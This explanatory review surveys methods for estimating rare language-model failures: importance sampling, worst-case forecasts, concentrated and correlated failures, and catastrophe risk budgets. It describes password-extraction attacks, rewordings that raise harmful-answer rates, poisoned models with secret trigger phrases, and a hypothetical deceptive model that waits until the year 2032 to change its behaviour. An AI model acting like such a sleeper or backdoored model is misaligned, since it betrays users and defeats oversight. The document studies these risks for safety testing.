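Even when the assumption holds, a test can miss a rare kind of query by chance. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) built an example in which users try to make a model reveal a password, and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimized attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of including at least one. When the test includes none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the worst case lies far above it.

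Schwarzer and Niekum found something similar with toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Chance variation among the top scores usually makes such forecasts too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues found fewer underestimates. Forecasts that tend to be too high on one set of queries can therefore be too low on another.

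Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst cases follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password example and, with gentler training, by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Such training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by getting worse. In one run without one, the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

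### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Some behaviors are too rare to measure by asking a model the same question repeatedly. Importance sampling uses a substitute model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. If an output *x* has probability *p*(*x*) under the original model and *q*(*x*) under the substitute, each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. Suppose a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the original model and a one-in-ten chance under the substitute. A thousand samples from the substitute will contain it about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.00001, so dividing their total by 1,000 gives one in a million.

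In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how often random inputs would make a particular token a model's top prediction. They tested the methods on models with one, two or four layers, using tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They established those probabilities from about four billion samples, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

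Importance sampling, which used a substitute distribution of inputs that favored the token, did best, but it has to find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton also tried estimating the probability from the network's internal activations, without finding such inputs. One version splits each set of activations into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines them, which turns 65,536 samples into over four billion combinations. It was more accurate than plain sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because the parts aren't independent.

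By 2026, researchers had extended importance sampling to complete answers. Angell and colleagues asked models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each question once, always choosing the most probable token. With 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Angell and colleagues then used a steering vector to create an unsafe version of each model, which let them estimate the probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

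Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create the substitute by training the model's weights toward the rare event. They tested this method on two models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters, and on events as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for training.

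Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event can be the last of nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied this to excessively long answers. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the longest answers, vary them and repeat. The method requires only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries. But the random prompts are unlike real requests, so the results don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in actual use.

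These searches need a signal that they are getting closer to a failure. Answer length provides one, but a secret trigger may not, since a nearly correct trigger can have no effect. Causing severe failures on purpose can also be dangerous, as Schwarzer and Niekum warn. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore looks for methods that don't require inputs on which the model behaves badly. The organization later developed a method that tracks correlations through a network. Its advantage over sampling grows as events get rarer, but Wu and colleagues have shown this mainly for networks with random weights.

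### Three patterns behind one average

An average failure rate of one in a million can arise in very different ways. Every query may have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, or one query in a million may fail every time while the rest never do. The failures may also occur only in response to a trigger that someone could seek out.

If a tester tries 10,000 random queries once each, the chance of seeing a failure is about 1% whether failures are spread evenly across queries or concentrated in a few that always fail. Repeating each query 100 times raises the chance to 63% if failures are evenly spread, but leaves it at 1% if they are concentrated. Repetition therefore helps testers find evenly spread failures, but they need a wider variety of queries to find concentrated ones.

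A user who gets a bad answer by chance can usually get a better one by asking again, but a user whose work depends on the kind of request where failures are concentrated will get a bad answer every time, even though the average failure rate is very low.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in simple math problems and found that failures were strongly concentrated. In three examples from different models, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. For gpt-oss-20b, that value was the fraction 2/7 in a question about colored balls. Concentration makes failures easier to fix once a developer finds them and makes importance sampling more efficient.

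The average failure rate is least useful for triggered failures, because a person who knows the trigger can use it in every query. A poisoned model that responds to a secret phrase may never fail in ordinary use but fail almost every time for the attacker. Guessing such a phrase is infeasible, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences.

An ordinary rewording can act as a trigger, even if nobody planted it or kept it secret. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful questions 25 times each without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the new ones. Once people share a wording like this, the average rate of harmful answers measured before then no longer holds.

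### Why copies fail together

A company can run a million copies of a model, but they all have the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail is just as likely to make any other copy fail. A million human workers, by contrast, have different training, habits and blind spots.

Suppose a million agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day. If failures are independent, about one agent fails per day on average, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in nine million. If all the failures instead have a common cause that occurs on one day in a million, the average is still one failure per day, but all million agents fail on the same day. An organization that could easily handle one failure a day might not survive a million in one day.

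The common cause might be a software update, a false report that many agents read, or the date. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests before 2032 might show no failures, and then every copy could change its behavior at about the same time.

Shared faults also weaken backups. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on one task in a million. If a tenth of the failures come from a shared fault, both fail on about one task in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Having the copies vote doesn't remove a shared fault, as Kim and colleagues confirmed on their math problems. One advantage of shared weights is that repairing the model repairs every copy.

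### Counting harm as well as events

A developer can compare rare behaviors by multiplying the expected count of each by its average harm per event. If one in 1,000 of a billion answers contains a formatting slip that wastes ten seconds, users lose about 2,800 hours in total. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its records once in 100 million answers, the same billion answers will include only ten deletions, but these could easily do more harm than the million slips.

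The rate per query is a useful measure for frequent, minor harms because the total is predictable, the developer can compensate people, and early cases provide information that helps prevent later ones. A catastrophe may leave no opportunity to compensate people or learn from early cases, so the relevant figure is the chance that it happens even once during the whole deployment.

Errors in the estimate also matter more for catastrophes. Suppose a developer's best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹² per query, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 10⁻⁸. Over a billion queries, the best estimate gives an expected 0.001 catastrophes. Including the 1% chance of error raises that to about 0.1.

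An estimate that is too low can therefore be much more costly than one that is too high. Wu and Hilton score an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

A tenfold underestimate has a penalty of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depends on how unequal these penalties are, and suggest that audits of catastrophic risk may do better with a method that tends to overestimate.

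The standard can't be a probability of zero, because no test could establish that and no useful system would meet it. Excessive caution would also deprive people of whatever benefits the model would have provided. But even a modest limit is hard to verify. Keeping the chance of any catastrophe in a billion queries below 1% requires a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ per query. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 billion tests without a catastrophe to demonstrate this.

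A separate safeguard that stops 99.9% of such failures would reduce the number of tests needed to 300 million. That rate must hold for the failures that get past the model's training, and a safeguard that is a copy of the same model may miss exactly those.

### When ignoring a rare behavior is justified

A minor behavior is safe to ignore if its expected number of occurrences over the whole deployment, multiplied by the harm from each, is tolerable. When tests have found no failures, the developer should use the rule of three's upper limit on the failure rate instead of assuming a rate of zero. The developer needs to update the calculation as use of the model grows.

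The harm must also be tolerable for the people most affected, because concentrated failures can make the model useless to a small group. If many copies could fail at once, the developer should judge the harm of the joint failure rather than multiply the harm of a single failure.

The average rate of a behavior is irrelevant if someone could find a trigger for it and would have a reason to use it. The developer can then ignore the behavior only if it would do little harm even when people cause it deliberately, or if a reliable safeguard prevents the harm.

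If a behavior could cause a catastrophe, the chance of it happening even once during the deployment must be acceptably low, with a generous allowance for errors in the estimate. Tests that find no failures can almost never establish this on their own, so the safety case must also rely on safeguards that don't share the model's weaknesses.
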